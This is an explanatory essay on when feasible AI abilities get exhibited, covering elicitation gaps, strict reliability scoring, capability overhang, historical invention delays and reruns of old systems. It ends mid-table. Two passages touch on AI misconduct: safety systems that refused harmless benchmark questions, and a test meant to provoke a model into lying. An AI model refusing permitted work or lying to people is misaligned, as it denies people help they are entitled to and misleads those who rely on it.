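# Forecasting when feasible AI capabilities will be exhibited

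## What does it mean for an AI ability to be feasible but not yet exhibited?

An ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is feasible when people could achieve it with a stated amount of knowledge, hardware, money and time, whether or not anyone has done so. It is exhibited once at least one recorded working instance exists, and publicly exhibited once outsiders can see that instance. An ability can be feasible for months or years before it is exhibited, perhaps because nobody has built the system, or because a company has built it but hasn't found the instructions that bring the ability out. A company that has found them may also tell no one, which delays public exhibition. These delays matter to forecasters because the record of what AI systems have done lags behind what they could do. They also matter to regulators, who have to decide how much to trust a test that a model failed.

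### Language models and how people test them

Most of the current debate concerns language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. Many also take images as input. Models usually choose each token with some randomness, so the same prompt (the text a user supplies) can produce a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. A small change in the prompt's wording can also change whether the answer is right.

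After the first large training run, developers train a model further in a stage called post-training. One method is fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Jack Clark (2023) described an early case, Alpaca, in *Import AI 321*. Stanford researchers made Alpaca for about $600 by fine-tuning Meta's language model LLaMA on sample answers they had generated with an OpenAI model. In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and the OpenAI model's won 89 times. Another method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks instead of copying examples, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

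Engineers often surround a finished model with a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as web search, a memory, and a loop in which it can act, check the result and act again. A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, and the attempt ends when the budget runs out, even if the model was close to an answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions written by subject experts across dozens of fields. Its developers made it because models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests.

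Elicitation means getting a trained model to show an ability through prompts, tools, more computing power or a small amount of further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a given test and what it could show with better elicitation.

### Four dates

People who ask when AI "could" do something may mean any of four dates. We can illustrate these with an invented language model, Heron, and the invented task of reconstructing a family tree from photographs of handwritten parish registers.

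| Date | Event | Status of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | The chips, training methods and scanned handwriting needed for a model like Heron all exist | A well-funded laboratory could build it |
| October 2024 | A company finishes training Heron | It exists in a trained model, and nobody knows |
| May 2025 | An engineer gives Heron a tool for enlarging parts of a photograph and a file for notes, and gets a correct tree | Exhibited inside the company |
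| August 2025 | The company publishes a demonstration | Publicly exhibited |

The whole wait is 26 months: 16 until someone builds the system, seven more until someone gets it to show the ability, and three more until the public hears. A sceptic who checked the public record in December 2024 would have found no AI system that could do the job, although Heron already could.

Real cases are often less orderly. A company may release a model before anyone has found the ability, and a user may then elicit it and publish the result on the same day. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from a European think tank, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people before discovering some of what it can do. The free version of ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

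The date when the ingredients became available is the hardest to determine, because it concerns a system that nobody built at the time. Brian Potter faced the same difficulty when he studied which past inventions could have come earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) summarises his study.

The difficulty with using the date of building is deciding whether the finished model really had the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through explicit training. If Heron had needed months of training on parish registers before it could read them, the October 2024 model would have lacked the ability, and the model that succeeded in May 2025 would in effect have been a new one. Light fine-tuning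 is hard to place in either category.

### The terms that "feasible" leaves open

"Feasible" has no definite meaning until someone states who would do the work, with what knowledge and money, for how long, and how reliably the result must perform. For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. The questionnaire defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This definition fixes the budget and the effort, so a university group with a tenth of the money would need a different date for the same task. The standard of performance had to come from each task's description. One task, for instance, required beating novices at half of a set of Atari games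 after 20 minutes of play.

Forecasts that use a definition of this kind are hard to check, because the laboratory in question may never try. For that reason, when Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they dropped the feasibility wording of an earlier survey and asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". They point out that this condition is harder to meet, because a milestone must be pursued as well as feasible. The change also made the two surveys harder to compare. An earlier date in the second survey had to reflect a change of opinion, while a later date might reflect only the expected delay between feasibility and achievement.

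One of their milestones shows how much the two readings can differ. In March 2020, DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark on Atari games. Researchers answering five or six months earlier had given the milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2024. Under the older wording, it was already feasible when they answered, since a leading laboratory finished the work in well under a year.

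Reliability is the condition people most often forget to state, and it can change the answer even for very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants of one task. The researchers asked each model every question six times, without tools.

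They then scored the same answers in several ways. The ordinary score is the share of tries that were correct. The strict score is the probability that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it tries each of the four variants four times. If a model answered a variant correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six were all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Multiplying these chances across the four variants gives the family's score. If a model gets just one of the 24 answers wrong, c is 5 for that variant and the fraction is 5/15, which cuts the family's score from 1 to a third.

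The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 86% on the strict score, which requires every answer to be right. Differences between models were also larger on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the bottom of the ranking, fell from 69% to 19%. Whether these models "can" count mugs or read a chart therefore depends on the standard. It also depends on reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score was 68% at its highest effort setting and 35% at a low one.

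Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail such tasks, they rarely lack the underlying ability, because the best of them solved at least one question in every family. That is a lenient measure, since a model needs only one success in sixteen tries spread over four different questions. The distribution of errors also complicates the conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had been random, it would have given sixteen correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions, and allowing it four tries at each question raised its score only to 97.9%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries and half from questions that it sometimes got right. These rates don't measure how often models err in everyday use,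 because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test.

Some definitions require reliability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", a term they define for machines. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a numerical definition, in which a task belongs to a model's feasible set when the probability of solving it within a given computing budget is at least δ, a threshold between 0 and 1. Below a much smaller threshold, ε, success is practically impossible. Many of the disputed tasks fall between ε and δ, where a model succeeds occasionally.

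### What a success proves and what a failure proves

One genuine success on a test proves that a model has an ability, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks one. CFG gives the example of researchers who run a hundred tests meant to provoke a model into lying. If it lies in one of them, they have strong evidence that it can lie. If it lies in none, they can reasonably think lying less likely, but some other situation might still bring it out.

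The word "genuine" matters because a model can answer correctly by luck or from memory. Blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question succeeds a quarter of the time, and the model may have seen the answer during training. These concerns nearly disappear for a long computer program that runs correctly or a new mathematical proof that a computer has checked, since nobody produces either by luck. Even then, a single success shows only that the probability of success is above zero under the conditions of that attempt, not that the model meets a threshold of 90%.

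Models can fail for many reasons besides inability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists random variation in the output, ambiguous wording and errors by the software that extracts the answer, and advises evaluators to diagnose a weakness only when a model fails consistently across similar items. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 3% of the failed attempts were refusals, in which the provider's safety system blocked a harmless question, and another 2% hit the output limit before reaching an answer. Counting such non-answers as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 63% to 67%. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to sort the errors. Among smaller models, it found 132 mistakes in simple text procedures, and in 42 of these the response worked out the right result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

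Sometimes a feasible ability has not been exhibited because nobody has asked for it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) studies solutions that break ordinary cause and effect, for example through supernatural events. Models tend not to offer these under standard prompts, but when the researchers asked for them outright in 90 extra trials, three models complied 80% to 87% of the time. The trials were exploratory and small, so they are limited evidence of how often models comply, but they establish that the models had the ability.

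A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that when AI companies evaluate their own models, the results reflect the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget that their staff tried, and an outsider with better tools, more computing power or different ideas may get more out of the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) adds that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about one testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them.

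If we take this asymmetry so far that we blame every failure on poor elicitation, no evidence could ever count against an ability, and anything could be called "feasible". Fixing the terms in advance mostly avoids this problem. Nobody can prove that no model can do a task, but people can test the claim that "a skilled team with this model, these tools and a month of work cannot get it to succeed half the time". Repeated failures by capable teams make that claim more credible, and how much more depends on the number and quality of their attempts.

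### Capability overhang

Abilities that a released model has but nobody has yet found or used are commonly called a capability overhang. Clark, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, applied the term to GPT-4 in March 2023, the week the model was released. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what the model could do, and that the uses seen so far were "the comparatively dumb ones". He expected the cleverer ones to emerge over months and years through "a process of collective discovery", and concluded that nobody knew the full range of possible misuses either.

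The size of the overhang may have changed since GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A commenter on the LessWrong post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* guesses that it has shrunk or held steady, because developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning, which already brings out many of the abilities that are easy to reach. The commenter thinks a gap could remain on messy real-world work, where success is hard to check and therefore hard to train for. This is one person's guess, based more on an argument about training methods than on measurements.

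### Exhibition and adoption

An ability counts as exhibited after one recorded success, even if the attempt was very expensive and no business wants the product. Widespread use is a separate matter, which depends on factors such as price, habit, law and trust. The roboticist Rodney Brooks assigns a separate time scale to the move from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption.

People easily confuse feasibility with adoption, even when a questionnaire warns them not to. Grace and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed to "think feasibility, not adoption" and asked about human-level AI in two ways. The combined forecasts gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and even odds that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a difference of about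 70 years is hard to justify. One explanation Grace and colleagues consider is that some respondents thought the question about occupations was asking when employers would actually replace people. Similarly, if archives were still paying clerks to transcribe parish registers in 2028, that would not be evidence about what Heron could do in 2024.

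## How long did past inventions wait after they became possible, and why?

AI is a young field with few completed waits to measure, so any estimate of a typical wait has to start with older technologies. In 2010, on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok gave the name "ideas behind their time" to ideas that people could have had much earlier than they did. His examples were randomised clinical trials, experimental economics and bullet time, the film effect in which the camera seems to circle a frozen scene. He distinguished these from ideas ahead of their time, such as Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, and ideas of their time, which several people have at once.

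### Potter's count

Examples like these show that long waits happen, but not how often. Brian Potter's 2026 study tries to count them. Potter began with 190 inventions from his earlier article, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He had taken them from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is limited to inventions with a profound, global and enduring effect on history and leaves out small improvements. Potter kept only the entries from 1800 to 1970, because records of earlier inventions have more gaps and historians may not yet have studied later ones.

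For each invention, Potter asked when a skilled team could have produced it, given five years and only the technology of its own period, which specifies most of what "feasible" leaves open. The study uses two dates because a single one would suggest more precision than the history allows. The earliest plausible date is when such a team might have succeeded. The straightforward date is later, when the team could have expected to succeed without unusual luck or brilliance. Estimating each pair of dates requires a short technical history, and Potter used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to make the estimates. He put the full prompt and the model's output for every invention online so that readers can check the reasoning behind each date.

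Of the 166 inventions dated in the exercise, 64% appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and 90% within 50 years of the straightforward date. The average of the two waits was more than a century for 18% of the inventions. Inventions made after 1900 had shorter waits than earlier ones.

Marginal Revolution takes the results as reassuring, since most useful technologies arrived fairly soon after they became possible. But "soon" here means within a working lifetime, which is little help in forecasting what an AI model will do next year. The shape of the distribution is more useful than its scale. Most waits were moderate and a minority were extremely long, so an average would describe neither group well.

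### The aeroplane, the valve and the turbojet

The Wright brothers' Flyer first flew in December 1903. Wood, wire and cloth for wings had existed for centuries, and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made around 2,000 glides in the 1890s, but earlier builders lacked one part, an engine with enough power for its weight. According to Marginal Revolution, such engines appeared around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight, about 15 years before the Flyer.

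That date assumes that a team could have solved every other problem within five years. The Wrights took about four. They learned to steer a glider by twisting its wings, built a wind tunnel when published figures for lift proved unreliable, and designed efficient propellers. Little of this work needed an engine, so a team in 1888 could have done it. A suitable engine also became much easier to make over the same period. When manufacturers failed to offer the Wrights one in 1903, their mechanic Charles Taylor built it in about six weeks. The date when an aeroplane became straightforward to build would therefore fall closer to 1900, which means the Wrights were hardly late by that measure.

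The Fleming valve of 1904 was the first practical vacuum tube, a glass bulb that lets electric current flow in only one direction. The parts it needed had existed for about twenty years. In the early 1880s, researchers at Thomas Edison's laboratory noticed that current could cross the empty space inside a lamp, from the hot filament to a separate metal plate. John Ambrose Fleming, who advised Edison's company in London, studied the effect during the same decade and found no important use for it. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi built a business on them in the late 1890s. Fleming, by then an adviser to Marconi's company, needed a better way to detect radio signals and remembered the effect he had studied in Edison's lamps.

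A team told in 1885 to build a one-way valve could probably have done so, but it could not have tested the valve as a radio detector because there was no radio yet. The wait for the same device was therefore about twenty years if we describe it as a one-way valve, and less than ten if we describe it as a radio detector. Anyone dating an ability has to say whether the date is for the device or for its use.

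The turbojet depended on several parts becoming good enough at once. A compressor squeezes air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins a turbine on its way out. The turbine has to drive the compressor, and only the energy left over can push the aircraft. Suppose a perfect compressor would need 1 unit of work and a perfect turbine would deliver 2. Real compressors and turbines waste some energy. If both are 60% efficient, the turbine delivers 1.2 units while the compressor needs 1/0.6, or 1.67, so the engine can't keep itself running. If both are 80% efficient, the turbine delivers 1.6 and the compressor needs 1.25, which leaves 0.35 for thrust. The break-even point in this simplified example is about 71%. Hotter gas also raises the turbine's output, but the blades have to survive the heat.

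John Barber patented a gas turbine in England in 1791, long before anyone could have built a useful one. Once compressors and heat-resistant alloys had improved, Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain independently developed jet engines. Whittle patented his design in Britain in 1930 and ran an engine in 1937, and von Ohain's engine powered a German aircraft in 1939. An observer in 1920 who judged progress by jet engine thrust would have seen none, because no jet engines existed yet, even though the components were steadily improving.

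### Why people left possible inventions unmade

Some inventions waited because nobody had stated the problem they solve. Gauze and thread are ancient, but surgeons began covering their mouths only in 1897. Joseph Lister had introduced antiseptic surgery thirty years before, but surgeons who followed him concentrated on wounds, hands, instruments and the air of the room. In Breslau, the bacteriologist Carl Flügge then showed that people spray droplets carrying bacteria when they talk, and the surgeon Johann Mikulicz began operating in a gauze mask. Potter's test gives such inventions very long waits because the imaginary team is told what to make. A team in 1700 could have sewn a mask in an afternoon, but no one had a reason to want one. The stethoscope, which Marginal Revolution lists among the inventions furthest behind their time, is a similar case. René Laennec's first one, in 1816, was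 a rolled sheet of paper. Listening closely to the chest became much more informative once doctors were matching what they heard in patients to the damage they found after death.

In other cases all the ideas existed but were spread among different people. In 1916 Albert Einstein proposed that light can trigger an atom in a high-energy state to give off more light, a process now called stimulated emission. Almost forty years later, in 1955 according to Physics World's *A century ago Einstein sparked the notion of the laser*, Charles Townes and his co-workers at Columbia University demonstrated the maser, which uses this process to amplify microwaves. Three years after that, Townes and Arthur Schawlow explained how to do the same with visible light, which gave the design for the laser.

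Siegman (2006), in *Einstein, masers, and lasers*, suggests a reason for the delay by asking whether Einstein, in 1916, would have come across an amplifier of any kind, or the idea of feeding a device's output back into it to keep it oscillating. These ideas belonged to radio engineering, a different field from the atomic physics of stimulated emission. Townes knew both fields because he had worked on radar during the Second World War before specialising in the spectra of molecules. The war also left laboratories with much better microwave equipment, so part of the delay was technical, but it is hard to say how much because the equipment and the people who understood it arrived together.

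An early version can also work so badly that people lose interest. Karl von Drais's dandy horse of 1817 had two wheels in a line, a seat and a steering bar, but no pedals, so the rider pushed it along with his feet. It showed that a moving rider can balance on two wheels, which might have seemed the hardest part, but it was heavy and rough to ride, and the fashion for it soon passed. Makers in Paris put pedals on the front wheel in the 1860s, more than forty years later.

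The first version of a technology nearly always has very little practical value, according to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), which draws on case studies of many major technologies by the research group AI Impacts. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took a whole day to carry a message about as long as two social media posts, and it failed after three weeks. The first laser made a spot too faint to photograph for publication. Korzekwa attributes this pattern to builders racing to cross a threshold and giving up everything else to reach it. The clearest exception he knows is the nuclear bomb, which the United States needed to be usable as a weapon straight away.

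Improvement is often fast after that. The greatest available brightness of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for over 15 years after the laser appeared in 1960. Notable but less famous advances tend to come shortly before a famous one. Before the laser, these included electric discharge lamps in the 1930s and an explosive flash in the early 1940s.

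Korzekwa also finds that experts disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. Alexander Fleming insisted that penicillin was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body, and Korzekwa blames widespread scepticism and misunderstanding for most of a ten-year delay in developing the drug. He writes that if AI follows the same pattern, researchers will still be arguing about whether an ability is feasible just before someone demonstrates it.

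He presents these as impressions, with examples, and gives a roughly 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. He mainly examined technologies that people had nominated as sudden jumps in progress, and his group favoured those with a clear measure of performance, so the sample probably exaggerates how dramatic invention usually is. The claim about poor first versions is safer, because a simple mechanism explains it and he found only one clear exception.

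Weak demand explains the elevator brake's delay better than any technical obstacle does. Elisha Otis's brake, from the early 1850s, used a spring that pushed catches into toothed rails if the rope broke. Springs, toothed rails and hoists were all old by then. But hoists mostly carried goods, and few people needed to ride in one because there were few tall buildings. The first passenger elevator with an Otis brake opened in a New York shop in 1857.

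In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress blog, measures an invention's delay from the point when it was both technically possible and could be sold at a price somebody would pay. Technical possibility covers scientific knowledge, components, materials and manufacturing methods. By this measure, the elevator brake was hardly delayed at all. Potter measures from the point when a team could have built the invention, regardless of demand, which may make the brake's delay centuries long. Potter's measure is the closer match for questions about AI abilities, since an ability can be feasible whether or not anyone would buy it.

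Chemists had known ether since the sixteenth century, and in 1800 Humphry Davy wrote that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, might be useful in surgery because it dulled pain. American doctors and dentists introduced the two as general anaesthetics only in the 1840s. One reason for the wait was that trials were dangerous. A surgeon had to make a patient unconscious without knowing what dose would kill, and then operate. In Japan, Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under a herbal anaesthetic in 1804. According to tradition, he had first tried the mixture on members of his family, and his wife lost her sight. Danger can't be the whole reason, since people had been inhaling ether and nitrous oxide for amusement for years. Many surgeons also regarded pain as an unavoidable part of their work and relied on speed to limit it.

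Finally, people sometimes hold back on purpose. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but did not pursue it because it would have harmed others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on his colleague Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and challenge trials, which infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster.

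AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines a form of geoengineering that would cool the planet by spreading fine particles high in the atmosphere. It estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries hold off because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. The research is scarce because most climate scientists oppose it, which makes funding hard to get, and because some environmental groups campaign against particular experiments.

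The other two cases, nuclear power and challenge trials, are less clear examples of a feasible technology that nobody made. Engineers have run nuclear power stations since the 1950s, so the countries that refuse them are resisting adoption. Researchers have also carried out challenge trials for several diseases, but regulators and drug companies held off using them against COVID-19 until it was too late to speed up the first vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that this delay led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. Geoengineering is the only one of the three that no country has yet carried out at scale, so it is the best evidence that deliberate restraint can keep something feasible from being exhibited.

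### What it takes to show that an invention could have come earlier

All these stories depend on a claim about when something became possible, and such claims are easy to get wrong. Crawford's earlier essay, *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, sets out rules for making them. The first is to describe the invention precisely, because a loose description can group very different machines together. For example, some people conclude that Rome could have had steam power because Hero of Alexandria described the aeolipile, a small steam-driven ball, in the first century. The aeolipile is a simple turbine, while the engines that drove eighteenth-century industry used pistons. By one analysis Crawford cites, James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque, or turning force, than the aeolipile.

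He also requires the invention to be practical, because a large enough difference in performance changes what a machine can be used for. ENIAC, the electronic computer that two engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, multiplied over 2,000 times faster than an earlier IBM machine built from electromagnetic switches. The IBM machine was probably not much faster than a person with a mechanical calculator.

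Crawford uses the computer as an example of good evidence that an invention was not yet possible. Governments and businesses badly wanted faster calculation, and several teams had built machines that worked but were too slow. A new component, the vacuum tube, then made them about a thousand times faster. He concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum-tube amplifier, which he dates to 1907. He is less sure whether the wait after 1907 was for more reliable tubes or for an idea. ENIAC used more than 17,000 tubes and its engineers worried about tube failures, but Crawford knows of no earlier attempt that failed because of unreliable tubes.

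Someone who claims that an invention could have come much earlier has a harder task, because they have to show that no part, material or manufacturing process was the obstacle. Crawford overlooked a possible obstacle when he described the dandy horse as wood with iron tyres, all ancient technology. A reader pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer and might have been essential. In his later article, Crawford says he was surprised that ships began signalling with systems of flags only in the late 1700s, until he learned that crews needed telescopes to make out the flags at a distance.

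Potter's study can't fully meet this standard. A language model working through 190 inventions is likely to overlook some necessary parts, such as bearings or telescopes, and each omission makes a wait look longer than it was. Hindsight has the same effect. Twisting a glider's wings to steer it seems simple to anyone who already knows that it works, and Claude learned from texts written after the answers were known. The model may also make a wait look too short by treating whatever the real inventor used as essential when an earlier team could have managed with a substitute. The 90% figure is more secure than the 18% figure because overlooked parts and hindsight probably matter more for very long waits. Claiming that something was possible for 300 years requires showing that none of the small improvements made in that time were necessary.

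The rule about practicality also affects how these waits compare with waits for AI abilities. Crawford calls a device a prototype if it works but is too weak or costly to use. He credits Edison's laboratory with inventing the light bulb, although others had already made bulbs that burned out quickly or needed platinum. An AI ability counts as exhibited after a single recorded success. When historians date an invention to its first practical version, the measured wait includes time spent improving something that already worked.

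Crawford roughly considers a delay of ten years or more normal between an important component and a commercial product, and two or three decades normal between a scientific discovery and a product. He expects waits of several decades in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and of centuries before that, because there were fewer inventors, less money and slower communication. By this standard, most of Potter's waits need no special explanation. In the later article, Crawford says he can't immediately think of any gap that his account leaves unexplained, not even the bicycle, which had once puzzled him. A reader objected that the account is hard to prove wrong because he can always explain a delay by appealing to social conditions. The objection is fair until someone measures those conditions independently, which Crawford once suggested as a project for an economics student.

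### Simultaneous invention

When several people independently invent the same thing at about the same time, we can use the coincidence to check claims that inventions waited long after becoming possible. Suppose the world's efforts on some problem produce a success about once a century. After one success, the chance of a second, independent one within five years would be only about 5%. If such coincidences are common, the odds of success must have risen shortly before, whether because a part became available, a need became urgent or some news reached everyone at once.

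In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that were made independently more than once, including the telephone, calculus and the theory of natural selection. Their list doesn't show how common this is, because nobody counted the discoveries made only once. Potter (2025) examined 190 famous inventions and found more than one serious effort or workable proposal for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72, or 38%. The share changed little between 1800 and 1970 and varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. Stainless steel, for example, had seven discoverers in four countries who did not know of one another.

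Whether two efforts were independent is often a matter of judgement. Thomas Hancock patented a process for hardening rubber in Britain, but he began work only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's product, so Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* does not treat the two as independent. Potter generally accepted historians' claims that efforts were independent, and he expects to have made some mistakes.

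The idea of using gas to prevent pain was more than forty years old when three Americans put anaesthesia into practice within five years of each other. Crawford Long operated under ether in 1842, Horace Wells had a tooth pulled under nitrous oxide in 1844, and William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in 1846. Such close timing would be unlikely if chance alone had governed the wait. Wells and Morton were dentists, and a likely explanation is that dentistry had become a competitive trade in which painless treatment would attract customers. Anaesthesia had been technically possible for a long time, but it may have arrived soon after demand for it appeared.

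In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Merton held that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are paying attention. In a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people make them independently, and that the ones made only once need explaining. But the 1963 paper also points out that historians count the people who succeeded and seldom know how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many capable people must work on a problem to make its solution likely within a given time. Merton argues that if a funding body pays only one group in order to avoid duplication, an "inevitable" discovery may not happen for years.

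Measured rates of independent discovery in ordinary research are also much lower than the famous cases suggest. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working towards. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%. A study of research on the shapes of proteins, a field with unusually complete records, found that 2.9% of the proteins had independent discoverers. Legal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patents.

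Clancy uses these rates to estimate waits. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is p each year, the chance that nobody makes it in t years is (1 − p)^t. An abandoned idea therefore has a 54% to 67% chance of still being undiscovered after twenty years if p is 2% to 3%, and a 12% chance if p is 10%. The calculation assumes a constant p, which Clancy doubts, but it shows how strongly the wait depends on the number of people looking. Proteins that seemed likely to attract many citations drew far more research groups. Clancy concludes that ideas have many potential discoverers when people can see that they will matter, but may wait a very long time if their importance becomes clear only afterwards.

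Potter's inventions are all important, so most of them belong to the well-supplied group. His list includes some whose value emerged late, such as electrical induction, and he found a high rate of multiple invention overall. But he did not separate those inventions from the rest, so the high overall rate is weak evidence against Clancy's concern.

### Waits that have not ended

Potter's list contains only things invented by 1970. It omits any invention that was possible in 1850 but appeared in 1990, and anything possible today that nobody has thought of. The inventions that have waited longest may be ones that no list can include, and leaving them out makes the typical wait look shorter.

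The effect can be large. Imagine 100 inventions that all become possible in 1900, each with a 1% chance of being made in any year. Their true average wait is 100 years. By 1970 about 51 of them exist, and a historian who studies those finds an average wait of 31 years and none longer than 70. The data omit the other 49 because nobody has made them yet. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They correct for it by counting the survivors along with the deaths, but a historian of technology has no list of possible inventions that nobody has made.

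When the number of inventions becoming possible each year is growing, any sample that starts from finished inventions and looks backwards will also contain too many short waits. Suppose that number doubles every 50 years, and that half of the inventions wait 20 years and half wait 100. The quick inventions made in a given year became possible 20 years earlier, and the slow ones 100 years earlier, when far fewer inventions were becoming possible. About three quarters of that year's inventions will be quick ones, although they are only half of the inventions that become possible.

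The shorter waits after 1900 are hard to interpret. Communication became faster, and companies and governments began paying many more people to do research, both of which should shorten delays. But many twentieth-century inventions depended on recent components. A device that needs a transistor wasn't possible before 1947, so on a list that ends in 1970, its wait can't exceed 23 years. To separate real acceleration from this effect, a study would have to track everything that became possible in a given decade, including what nobody made.

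Isolated communities can reveal some of the waits missing from the historical record, because one side's discoveries show what the other side could have found. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematicians had limited contact during the Cold War. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. Old computers allow a more direct test, since programmers can run modern chess programs and neural networks on them to see what the hardware could have done all along.

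## Could well-known AI systems have been built years earlier?

In a rerun, programmers apply recent methods to a computer or dataset from the past and measure the result. If an old machine performs well with new software, the machine can't have been what held people back. How much a rerun proves depends on what the programmers left unchanged.

### Chess on a desktop computer from 1994

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. It was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, and its strength came mostly from the number of positions it examined. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke (2020) asked how well modern software would have played on an ordinary computer of that period.

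The test used Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. To imitate slower processors, hippke reduced the number of positions the program could examine, but kept the program itself, its memory and its thinking time per game the same. Slowed copies of Stockfish played about 10,000 games against one another and against older programs. hippke converted the results to Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. hippke then used old benchmarks to match each speed to a year.

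At 2019 speeds, Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400. Slowed to 68 million instructions a second, it was rated about 2,850, Kasparov's level. Intel's 486 chip of 1994 ran at about 70 million, so a desktop computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Stockfish's advantage over the best programs of each year equaled at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The advantage was smaller on older machines, which are too slow to look far ahead with any software.

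The ratings come from games between programs, and the year matched to each speed could be off by up to two years. Memory is a bigger concern. In the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke says that the test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486.

The test also counts only the computation used to play, not the computation used to develop the program. Stockfish's developers improved it by running millions of trial games on volunteers' computers, which nobody could have done in 1994. The omission matters even more for Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned by playing vast numbers of games against itself on modern hardware. By hippke's estimate, the finished network would be rated about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but a Pentium could not have trained it.

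### A digit recogniser from 1989

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Training adjusts its parameters, which are the strengths of the connections between those units. In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a network with about 10,000 parameters to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and asked how much he could improve it using research from the intervening 33 years.

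He kept the number of training images at 7,291, kept the network almost the same size, and required the new version to classify an image as quickly as the old one. The original images had been lost, so he shrank pictures from a similar collection. His copy of the 1989 design made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images, while LeCun's team had reported 102. He then added later methods one at a time, keeping each change as he made the next.

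| Change | Mistakes on the test images |
|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 82 |
| A different measure of error during training | 87 |
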